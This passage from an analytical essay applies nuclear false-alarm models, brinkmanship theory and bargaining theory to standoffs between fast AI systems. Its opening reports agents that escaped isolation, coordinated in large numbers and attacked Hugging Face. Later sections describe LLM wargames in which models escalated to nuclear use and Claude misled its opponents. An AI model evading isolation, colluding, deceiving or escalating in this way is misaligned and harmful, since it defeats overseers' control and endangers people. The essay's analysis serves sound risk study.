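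An incident in July 2026 also gives some evidence of how much AI agents can interact in a few days. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of nearly ten a minute. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages.

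The agents averaged only about 58 messages or files each over five days, which a busy office worker could match, although many agents were active for only part of that time. The total was high more because there were many agents than because each one worked quickly, so it is evidence about the number of copies more than about s. The agents were also cooperating, so we can't tell from their messages how often two rivals would come into conflict.

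How quickly the whole group changed course matters more for a standoff. Between early morning and afternoon on 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during that period quickly took part. A human supervisor who checked on them once a day could have missed the entire change.

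## False alarms and misreadings

When a warning system reports an attack, its operators have to find out whether the report is true before it is too late to respond. Faster thinking can shorten the time this takes, called the resolution time. But faster weapons can also shorten the decision time, which is how long the operators have before it is too late. In models of nuclear false alarms, the risk that an alarm won't be resolved in time depends heavily on the ratio between the two.

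### How a false alarm becomes a launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The disaster here is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to an attack that is not happening. Alarms arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and each can pass through up to three stages, which follow the procedure at NORAD:

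1. One type of sensor, such as a satellite, reports a possible launch. Officers hold a "missile display conference" and investigate.
2. If a second type of sensor, such as a radar, seems to confirm the report, NORAD calls a "threat assessment conference".
3. If NORAD has high confidence in the threat, it calls a "missile attack conference". The president then decides whether to launch before incoming warheads can prevent a coordinated response.

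The yearly rate of mistaken launches is the sum over all the kinds of alarm:

$$x = \sum_i x_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

Here x_i is the yearly rate of one kind of alarm, and each p_ij is the chance that one of the conditions for a launch holds. For a middle-level alarm, the conditions are that it rises to the top level and that the president then orders a launch.

In a crisis, a low-level alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach the president. According to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence already points to an attack, so a warning from one sensor is enough. NORAD could also treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

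The alarm rates come from NORAD's own figures, which *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) lists by year. Low-level conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 149 in 1980 and 255 in 1983. There were two threat assessment conferences a year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the other years. The United States is not known to have held a missile attack conference. Marsh attributes the rise in low-level alarms to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The count therefore depends partly on how readily officers investigate, and an AI system that watched many more sensors could easily have far more alarms without being in more danger.

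Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia has similar alarm rates and procedures. They put the frequency of crises between zero and six per century, with two as the most likely, and their length between 13 and 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges.

### What the model finds

The model by Barrett and colleagues gives an average 2 per cent chance of mistaken nuclear war each year. The median is 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fall between 0.02 and 7 per cent. These figures are the same in the June 2013 preprint and the published version. At a steady risk of 2 per cent a year, the median time before a mistaken nuclear war would be about 35 years, or about 77 years at 0.9 per cent.

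If leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average risk falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. Crises therefore account for roughly half of the average risk. Yet the assumed frequency and length of crises imply only about 14 hours of crisis in an average year, so an hour of crisis would be several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

The weakest inputs are the chances that a president would launch. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treat every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. For calm periods, they use a formula for events that have never happened in n opportunities, which gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2). They count one opportunity, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the average is one in three. If that alarm never reached President Yeltsin for a decision, as Podvig suspects, n is zero and the average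 rises to one in two, so removing a near miss from the record would increase the estimated risk. It is hard to believe that leaders would launch in response to a third of all such alarms in peacetime, so this part of the estimate is probably too high. Barrett and colleagues accept that some inputs are probably overestimates, but point out that the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail.

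### Decision time and resolution time

Let w be the decision time and y the average resolution time. If operators have the same chance of resolving an alarm in each minute, however long they have already spent on it, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is

$$p = e^{-w/y}$$

This is the survival formula for a constant hazard, applied to an alarm instead of a standoff. Only the ratio w/y matters. Having fifteen minutes to resolve an alarm that takes three minutes on average gives the same chance of resolving it in time as having fifteen hours for one that takes three hours on average.

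Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days and each side has low-level alarms at the 1980 rate of 149 a year. The two sides together can expect N = 24.5 alarms during the crisis, and the chance that at least one stays unresolved is

$$P = 1 - e^{-N e^{-w/y}}$$

An unresolved alarm leads to war only if the leaders believe it. The last column of the table assumes that one unresolved alarm in twenty leads to a launch.

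| w/y | One alarm stays unresolved | At least one does in the crisis | The crisis ends in a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 70% | 6% |
| 1 | 37% | almost 100% | 36% |

A modest loss of decision time can therefore turn unresolved alarms from a rare problem into a likely one. In the supplement, the average time needed to resolve an alarm is most likely 3.5 minutes. If a side is prepared to launch on a warning from a single type of sensor, its most likely decision time for missiles fired from the other's territory is about 20 minutes for the United States and 16 for Russia. These are 5.8 and 4.6 times the average resolution time, so at most about 1 per cent of alarms stay unresolved. An apparent attack from a submarine near the coast leaves the United States 3.25 minutes and Russia almost none. About 40 per cent of such alarms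 would stay unresolved in the United States, and nearly all in Russia.

This is why moving submarines makes such a large difference in the model. If both countries kept their submarines far enough away that the missiles on board gave as much warning as land-based ones, and each believed the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. The number of alarms and the time needed to check them would stay the same.

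More alarmingly, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. In the example above, a ratio of about 3.6 would give the same 50 per cent chance of an unresolved alarm. Wallace and colleagues assumed that both superpowers would be ready to launch on warning, and cited evidence that both expected a serious crisis to force them into that posture.

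Marsh had already objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which counted every missile display conference as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if time ran out. NORAD counts an event as a false alarm only if it leads to a threat assessment conference, and there were only six of those from 1977 to 1983. The objection is sound, because a president can always decline to launch, but it does not affect the finding that he might have to decide without knowing whether the attack was real.

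Waiting for a second type of sensor to confirm an alarm rules out most false alarms. Suppose satellites and radars independently produce 100 false alarms a year each, lasting 3.5 minutes on average. A satellite alarm and a radar alarm would overlap for at least three minutes, Marsh's minimum time for carrying out a launch order, only about once in 40 years. Both would also have to show missiles with the same origin and destination.

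But this protection depends on the sensors failing separately. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for RAND, Barrett points out that it does not help when the fault lies outside the sensors, as with the faulty computer chip that produced a NORAD alarm in 1980. Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. Marsh estimates that it confirms a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after the missile leaves. If a submarine fires from 1,000 miles away, the president has at most 3.5 minutes left if confirmation comes at 5.5 minutes, and none if it comes at 9.5.

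The formula also assumes that each extra minute reduces the share of unresolved alarms by the same proportion. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted this assumption for mathematical reasons, without data on actual resolution times. Some alarms may be much harder to resolve than others. For example, 99 per cent might take three minutes on average and the other 1 per cent thirty. With 21 minutes to decide, about 0.6 per cent of alarms would stay unresolved, nearly four times the share the formula gives for the same overall average. Doubling the time would reduce this only to about 0.25 per cent, because nearly all the remaining alarms would be hard ones. A rival or third party trying to cause a false alarm would try to make it hard to resolve.

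### When attacks speed up and checking does not

If attacks and checks both became a thousand times faster, w/y would stay the same, and so would the chance that any one alarm goes unresolved. Speed changes that chance only if attacks and checks speed up by different factors.

Suppose the decision time is 15 minutes and the average resolution time is three minutes. Two of those three minutes are spent thinking, and the third is a wait that faster thinking would not shorten, such as waiting for a satellite to come into view.

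| What becomes 1,000 times faster | Decision time | Resolution time | w/y | Alarm stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 | 0.7% |
| The attack and all the checking | 0.9 seconds | 0.18 seconds | 5 | 0.7% |
| Only the thinking | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 15 | 0.00003% |
| The attack and the thinking | 0.9 seconds | 1 minute | 0.015 | 98.5% |

Fast thinkers who threaten each other with slow weapons would therefore be much safer from false alarms than people are. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that recognizing a nuclear launch sooner could give leaders some more time to think. The last row is the dangerous case, because a software attack could take less than a second, while the defender might need to send a drone to a power station that has stopped responding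 or ask a person for permission. Requiring people to confirm every warning adds minutes to the resolution time, so it is a safeguard only if the system can safely wait that long.

More frequent alarms also raise the risk, even if w/y stays the same. If alarms came a thousand times as often in the 30-day crisis, there would be about 24,500 of them. With w/y at 5, the rivals could expect 165 unresolved alarms instead of a 15 per cent chance of one. Keeping the chance at 15 per cent would require a w/y of about 12. Each tenfold increase in alarms requires adding 2.3 to w/y to keep the risk the same. This is not difficult if checking is quick and the weapons are slow, but it may be impossible if the last minute of checking can't be shortened.

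### Why an alarm is more convincing in a crisis

Podvig writes that a crisis could make a false alarm significantly more dangerous. One reason is that a sensible leader should take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis. Suppose a sensor never misses an attack but gives 149 false alarms a year, or one every 59 hours. In calm times, the chance that a real attack begins in any given hour might be one in ten million, or about 0.1 per cent a year. An alarm then has roughly a 1 in 170,000 chance of being real. In a crisis, the hourly chance of attack might be one in a thousand. Over thirteen days, that adds up to slightly less than the lower end of President Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis. An alarm from the same sensor now has about a 1 in 18 chance of being real.

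The response to an alarm can also create new evidence for it. An account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how this might happen. One side gets a false alarm and raises the readiness of its forces while it checks. The other side notices and prepares its own forces, which seems to confirm the original alarm. If each alarm leads to r further alarms on average, a single false alarm leads to

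$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

alarms in all, as long as r is below 1. That is two alarms if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Human forces take time to change their readiness, so someone may discover the mistake after the first round. Two automated systems that each respond within a twentieth of a second could go through 600 rounds in the minute it takes to check the first alarm.

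People who supervise such systems may be a weak check on them. Horowitz describes research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a task with or without the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to report and following its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also notes that developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. The same would be true of a system that watched for an attack by another AI.

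### What automated markets show

Stock markets provide the best-known record of machines reacting to each other faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. The two federal market regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It began when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

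An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. For an AI system at s = 1,000, five seconds would allow 83 minutes of thought. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier.

Smaller disturbances are common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson and colleagues, 2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds, which was too fast for a person to step in. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes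 such events largely to market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges, especially a type of order that can sweep through several prices at once. If this is right, these events reflect the market's design as much as the speed of the machines.

This record supports the idea that a loop between fast programs can start without hostile intent and move too fast for people to supervise. It also shows that a very short pause can stop one. But the exchange could impose that pause on everyone, whereas no one has the authority to halt both sides of a standoff. Nor can anyone cancel an attack on a power grid the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. Markets also have thousands of participants, and some of them profit by buying when prices fall too far, which pushes prices back up. Two rivals who fear each other may have nothing similar. The rate of 14 spikes a day therefore cannot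 be used to estimate how often AI rivals would come close to war.

### Forces that need no fast answer

A side with second-strike capability can survive an attack and still retaliate, so it can wait to see whether any damage occurs before deciding whether a warning is true. If it has a whole day to resolve alarms that take an hour on average, w/y is 24, and fewer than one alarm in ten billion would stay unresolved.

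Horowitz expects that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that its forces would survive a first strike, the less reason it will have to accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed. He suggests that vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to accept it. He bases this on theory, because there is still very little evidence of how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. If the same holds for AI rivals, the more vulnerable side would be more likely to shorten its own checks, which would also put its rival at risk.

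Even a country with secure nuclear forces may be prepared to launch before it has confirmed an attack. The Arms Control Association notes that the American and Russian leaders both keep the option of retaliating before they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their territory, although each side has far more warheads than it needs to deter an attack. In the RAND paper, Barrett reports that some Russian analysts prefer launching on warning because it would preserve deterrence even if Russia's forces could not survive a first strike. Their argument is reasonable for a vulnerable force, but the policy strengthens the threat of retaliation at the risk of starting a war by mistake.

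AI could also make forces easier to find. Horowitz describes how drones and sensor networks might track mobile missile launchers and submarines, which would make states less confident that their forces could survive a first strike and so less able to wait when a warning might be false. He doubts this will be easy, because an attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the information to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Even a large sensor network would struggle to follow submarines underwater.

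### Whether AI systems could ride out an attack

An AI system could divide its retaliatory weapons among many hidden stores that are disconnected from any network. If it had a hundred stores, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least five would survive is about 98 per cent.

Independence is harder to achieve with software. If all the stores run the same program, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has found a flaw that disables it, the chance that at least five survive falls to about 93 per cent. Adding more stores could never raise it above 95 per cent. Easy copying makes this common-mode failure worse, because every copy has the same flaw. Using several different designs would help more than making many copies of one.

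An attack might also change the victim's decisions instead of destroying its forces. A nuclear strike can kill a president, but it cannot make the successor loyal to the enemy. An intruder who gained control of an AI system, however, might be able to rewrite its instructions so that its surviving weapons stayed idle. A clean copy kept offline could take over, but it would first have to discover that the original had been compromised.

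Waiting for damage would not prevent every misreading either. A blackout or a burning data centre could result from an attack by the rival or someone else, or from an accident, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. A system with secure forces would at least have time to investigate.

A disconnected store has to work out for itself whether an attack has taken place, and the obvious sign is losing contact with its owner. Communications also fail for ordinary reasons, so false alarms are again possible. The same formula applies, except that the owner now chooses the decision time. Suppose a hundred stores each lose contact ten times a year, for six hours on average, and each is set to retaliate after three days of silence. The ratio of decision time to average outage is 12, and the chance of a mistaken attack is about 0.6 per cent a year. If the stores wait a week,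 the risk becomes negligible, unless some outages last far longer than the average suggests.

A week is a long time to stay hidden from a fast rival, which at s = 1,000 would have 19 years' worth of thinking time to work out where the remaining stores were. But it would still have to search for them with aircraft, drones and sensors that move no faster than before. An AI system's ability to survive an attack therefore depends more on how well it can hide and protect physical equipment than on how fast either side thinks.

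## Miscalculation in crises and during shifts of power

A war can begin even when every warning system works and both sides know exactly what has happened. Each side still has to guess how much danger the other will accept before backing down, and how strong the other will be in a year. Rivals in a crisis may also deliberately raise the risk of war to put pressure on each other.

### Raising the risk on purpose

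A threat of all-out war is hard to believe when war would ruin both sides, because carrying it out would be worse than giving way. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed an alternative he called the threat that leaves something to chance. One side takes a step that might lead to war, such as moving its forces close to the rival's, and keeps up the danger until one side yields. This threat is easier to believe because a leader who would never order mutual destruction might still accept a 1 per cent chance of it.

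The political scientist Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models of brinkmanship in the late 1980s. At each stage, a side can yield or raise the shared risk of disaster. Let V be the value of winning the dispute and L the loss from war, with yielding counted as zero. The greatest risk that a side should accept in return for a certain win is

$$R = \frac{V}{V+L}$$

This is the side's resolve, which is about 17 per cent if V = 20 and L = 100. If both sides know each other's resolve, the less resolved side yields at once and neither side runs any risk. A crisis becomes dangerous when they are unsure of each other's resolve, because each can hope that the other is about to yield.

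In a simple version, both sides decide at the same moment whether to yield. If neither does, they take another step, which carries a risk r of war, and then decide again. Yielding and holding out are equally attractive when the chance that the rival yields at that moment is

$$q = \frac{rL}{V+rL}$$

With r at 1 per cent, q is about 4.8 per cent. If both sides yield at that rate, the crisis has about a 9 per cent chance of ending in war. The total risk over a long crisis can exceed what the prize justified. After twenty steps it is 18 per cent, which is more than either side's resolve. Even so, both sides may have chosen correctly at every step, because the risk they have already survived no longer affects the choice.

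Leaders may also misjudge the risk they are running. If Kennedy knowingly accepted a one-in-three risk of nuclear war over Cuba, he must have considered winning half as good as such a war would be bad. More likely, much of the danger was unintended, or his estimate of the risk was too high.

### Why safer procedures may not make a crisis safer

Suppose a new safeguard halves the risk of each step in this example, to 0.5 per cent. The chance that the crisis ends in war stays at about 9 per cent. Each side now yields only about 2.4 per cent of the time at each decision, so the crisis lasts about twice as many steps. For small steps, the chance of war approaches V/(V + 2L), which does not depend on r. If the smallest possible step carried a 20 per cent risk, the chance of war would fall to about 6 per cent, because both sides would yield sooner.

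A side may even remove a safeguard because the safeguard weakens its threat. It could let local commanders decide when to fire, or switch off an automatic pause. An AI system could control the added risk precisely by connecting its weapons to a random number generator with a 1 per cent chance of firing them. The rival would still need a way to check that the connection was real.

However, a safeguard can lead rivals to act more boldly only if they know about the danger it reduces and use that danger to apply pressure. Nobody gains a concession from a worn-out component that might fail in a calm month, so bolder behavior doesn't offset the benefit of replacing it. The same is true of dangers that neither side has noticed. The example also assumes that only fear of war makes a side stop. If a side would stop after five steps anyway, perhaps because it has run out of forces to move, halving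 the risk of each step halves the risk of war over the whole crisis.

Better information about the rival's resolve also helps, because it lets the less resolved side yield early. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its own resolve, so reliable information is hard to get.

### Deliberate risk at high speed

Extra thinking time can reduce mistakes, but it does not reduce a risk that the sides take deliberately. If crises came once a week, as in the earlier example with s = 1,000, and each had a 9 per cent chance of ending in war, the median time before deterrence failed would be about seven weeks.

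The result is very different if faster rivals quarrel over smaller prizes. When V is small compared with L and the steps are also small, the chance of war in a crisis is roughly proportional to V. If there are a thousand times as many crises, each over a prize worth a thousandth as much, the chance of war in each falls from about 9 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The yearly hazard stays at roughly 0.5 per cent, the same as for one large crisis every twenty years. In the scaling formula, b is then close to 1 for this part of the risk. If the prizes do not shrink, b is close to 0 and the hazard rises in proportion to the number of crises.

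Many disputes between AI systems might be minor, such as one over access to a single network, but a dispute over a technology that could disarm one side would be serious even if such disputes were common.

### High costs and shifting power

Two theories disagree about how much a change in relative strength matters when war would be extremely destructive. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that the destructiveness of war makes deterrence robust. In their model, each side will not start a war if it expects to suffer more than a certain level of damage, but will still consider one if it expects damage below a second, lower level. The two sides deter each other once each can inflict more damage than the other's upper limit. Additional weapons then make the peace safer because they leave a margin for technical surprises. By their account, the superpowers reached mutual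 deterrence around 1974, after a more dangerous period in which only one or neither could deter the other. If either side built an effective defence, mutual deterrence could end.

Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, reject the idea that the threat of heavy losses is enough to keep the peace. They assume that leaders weigh the gains and losses of fighting against those of not fighting, however large the losses. On this view, the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading power and overtakes it. While the leader is clearly ahead, the challenger cannot win and the leader has little reason to change an arrangement that suits it. At parity, either side might win, so both war and stable deterrence are possible.

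Kugler and Zagare rank the outcomes for each side at parity, from best to worst: winning without a fight, keeping the status quo, war, and giving way. If both sides judge their strength correctly and think several moves ahead, neither challenges the other, because a challenge would lead to war and both prefer the status quo. But a dissatisfied side that overestimates its own strength expects the rival to give way, so it issues a challenge. The rival resists, and war follows. If the rival underestimates its own strength, it gives way instead. A side that is content with the status quo has no reason to challenge, even if it is overconfident.

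The evidence supports the claim that parity is dangerous but does not make war inevitable. According to Kugler and Zagare, about half of the recorded power transitions between major powers led to a major war. They also point out that the Soviet Union did not attack China while China's nuclear force was still too small to deter it, which the classical view can explain only as luck. But the transitions that ended in war came before nuclear weapons, and a ranking of outcomes does not reflect how bad each one is, so it is the same whether war would mean losing a province or a civilisation.

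The ranking also places war above giving way. If retaliation would ruin both sides, that order is probably wrong, and a side can resist only by gradually raising the risk of war, as Schelling described. Intriligator and Brito therefore have the better argument as long as retaliation is certain. There is more reason to worry about parity when a new technology puts retaliation in doubt.

### Why a falling side may strike early

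War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this bargaining model, which he takes from the political scientist James Fearon, to ask why rivals sometimes fight anyway. He applies it to conflict between AI systems and people, but the reasoning works for any two rivals.

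Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of everything in dispute and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40 per cent from war, so both would be better off with an equal split. The bargain can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If one puts its chance at 70 per cent and the other at 60 per cent, they expect 56 and 48 per cent from war, which add up to 104 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common when AI systems are involved, because their abilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier wars to learn from.

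This kind of error is much less likely to lead to war when war would be very destructive. If war would destroy more than half of what is in dispute, some bargain is better for both sides than fighting, even if each is certain that it would win.

A shift in power can prevent a bargain even when neither side is mistaken. Suppose two rivals divide a fixed output of electricity and chips each year. A war would destroy 20 per cent of that output, and the winner would keep the rest for 20 years. One side has an even chance of winning now, but only a 20 per cent chance from next year. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 20, or 8 years' worth of output. If it waits, the rival can offer it at most all of the first year's output. After that, it can count only on what it could win by fighting, 0.2 × 0.8 × 19, or about 3 years' worth. That makes about 4 in total, half of what it expects from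 attacking. The rival could promise a larger share later, but by then it would be strong enough to break the promise.

A slower decline makes a deal possible. If the falling side's chance of winning drops by three percentage points a year for ten years, waiting one year is worth up to 1 + 0.47 × 0.8 × 19, or about 8.1 years of output, slightly more than the 8 it expects from attacking now. Fearon likewise argued that bargaining can reliably prevent war when power shifts continuously.

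In the example, fast-thinking rivals cannot handle a faster decline by negotiating more often. Suppose the same ten drops happen over ten weeks and the rivals strike a new bargain every week. The 20 years contain 1,040 weeks, so attacking at the start is worth 416 weeks of output, while waiting a week is worth at most about 392. The falling side loses more in a week than its rival can hand over in that time, because power stations and chip factories don't produce more when their owners think faster.

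The destruction a war would cause is also a weaker deterrent when power shifts rapidly. If the declining side's chance of winning drops from 50 to 20 per cent after one year, war would have to destroy about 84 per cent of the output before waiting became better than attacking. If the decline takes ten weeks, war would have to destroy about 97 per cent.

A falling side has other reasons to hurry. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, observes that a rapid shift in power leaves the falling side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a standard example of a preventive strike, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. The rising side may expect a preventive attack and strike first.

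Some bargains create the shift in power that the sides fear. If the dispute is about whether an AI system may improve itself, any compromise that allows some improvement also gives that system more power. A ban on self-improvement for both sides would avoid this problem, but only if it were binding and each side could check that the other was complying.

### Many shifts in one human year

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that defence planning has relied on science advancing and forces being built at compatible speeds, and that AI will make science advance too fast for this to continue. Construction of the first submarine in a new American class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. But AI has already brought some scientific results forward by decades. At the pace of progress before 2016, predictions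 of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

In the earlier example, a discovery that threatens one side's second-strike capability occurs every four months instead of every 30 years. If a hardened force takes ten years to build, about 30 such discoveries occur before it is ready. If each one carries a 1 per cent chance of preventive war, the chance of war over the decade is about 26 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent at the human pace.

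Some of these discoveries would favour one side and some the other, so the lead might change hands often, which would not necessarily calm the rivals. Suppose one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning for the next two years and an even chance after that. With the same 20-year prize, attacking now is worth 12.8 years of output. If it waits, it can get at most two years of full output and then expect 7.2 years' worth, or 9.2 in all. A temporary leader therefore has the same reason to attack as any other side that expects to decline.

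In these examples, each discovery changes military strength immediately. In practice, a new way to find hidden forces might require thousands of sensors and aircraft. Building them takes time and gives the other side some warning. Such shifts could not come every four months unless factories had sped up too. A discovery that works entirely through software could take effect much sooner.

Holding several different means of retaliation would help, since one discovery is unlikely to defeat them all. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends this over trying to modify existing weapons fast enough, but acknowledges that it could lead to a destabilising arms race.

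### When waiting offers no protection

Sometimes a side expects disaster whether it acts or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this a "suicide region", in which two rivals race to deploy an AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

In this model, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, V its value to the first side to deploy it, D the damage to each side if it is unsafe, and I the cost of deployment. If the second side gets nothing, the two payoffs are

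$$\text{First: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad \text{Second: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a side compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But going first has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If π is one half, I = 1 and D = 100, each side prefers to go first once V exceeds 2, but expects deployment to leave it worse off unless V exceeds 102. Between those values, in the suicide region, both sides race towards an outcome they expect to be bad. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 202 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse possible disaster widens the region without making either side less willing to race.

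Retaliation would change this, because a side that waited could then expect to survive. The model's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if one does not. Suppose the chance that it will is k. The damage no longer cancels completely, and going first is better only if V exceeds

$$\frac{I+(1-k)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

The threshold rises from 2 to 12 at k = 0.9 and to 102 at k = 0. Even a small chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again. The model is most relevant to a standoff when a side expects to lose its second-strike capability soon and is almost certain that the rival will exploit the loss.

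Overconfidence makes the race worse. If a side thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, going first seems to reduce the danger. With D = 100, this adds 10 to the apparent benefit of going first, so the side would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both sides can believe this about each other, but at least one must be wrong.

### Experiments with AI models in simulated crises

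The only direct evidence of how AI systems handle brinkmanship comes from several simulated crises in which language models played national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in those games escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

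Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then, without knowing the other's choice, chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

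| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

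Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons one time in six and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75 per cent of the time. In one of these, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. A losing side near a deadline is in much the same position as a falling power, because waiting guarantees defeat. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

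The games also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three levels more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. All three wars happened in games with deadlines.

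This resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, since each nuclear-level step carried a risk that the model taking it did not fully control. The models sometimes tried to exploit this risk. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude misled its opponents more systematically. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced.

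Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models to advise a state in a single multiple-choice question. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the countries and wording. Each model answered every version five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models more often recommended threatening to use them, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

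Single questions cannot simulate an approaching deadline or an accident. The closest test added two sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased the share of nuclear threats and uses by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The choice of country had a larger effect. The average share was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

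### What the games can show about the risk per crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the large gap between their results cannot be due only to the choice of models. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in one experiment and single answers in the other. Games in Payne's tournament averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, 27 per cent of games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent.

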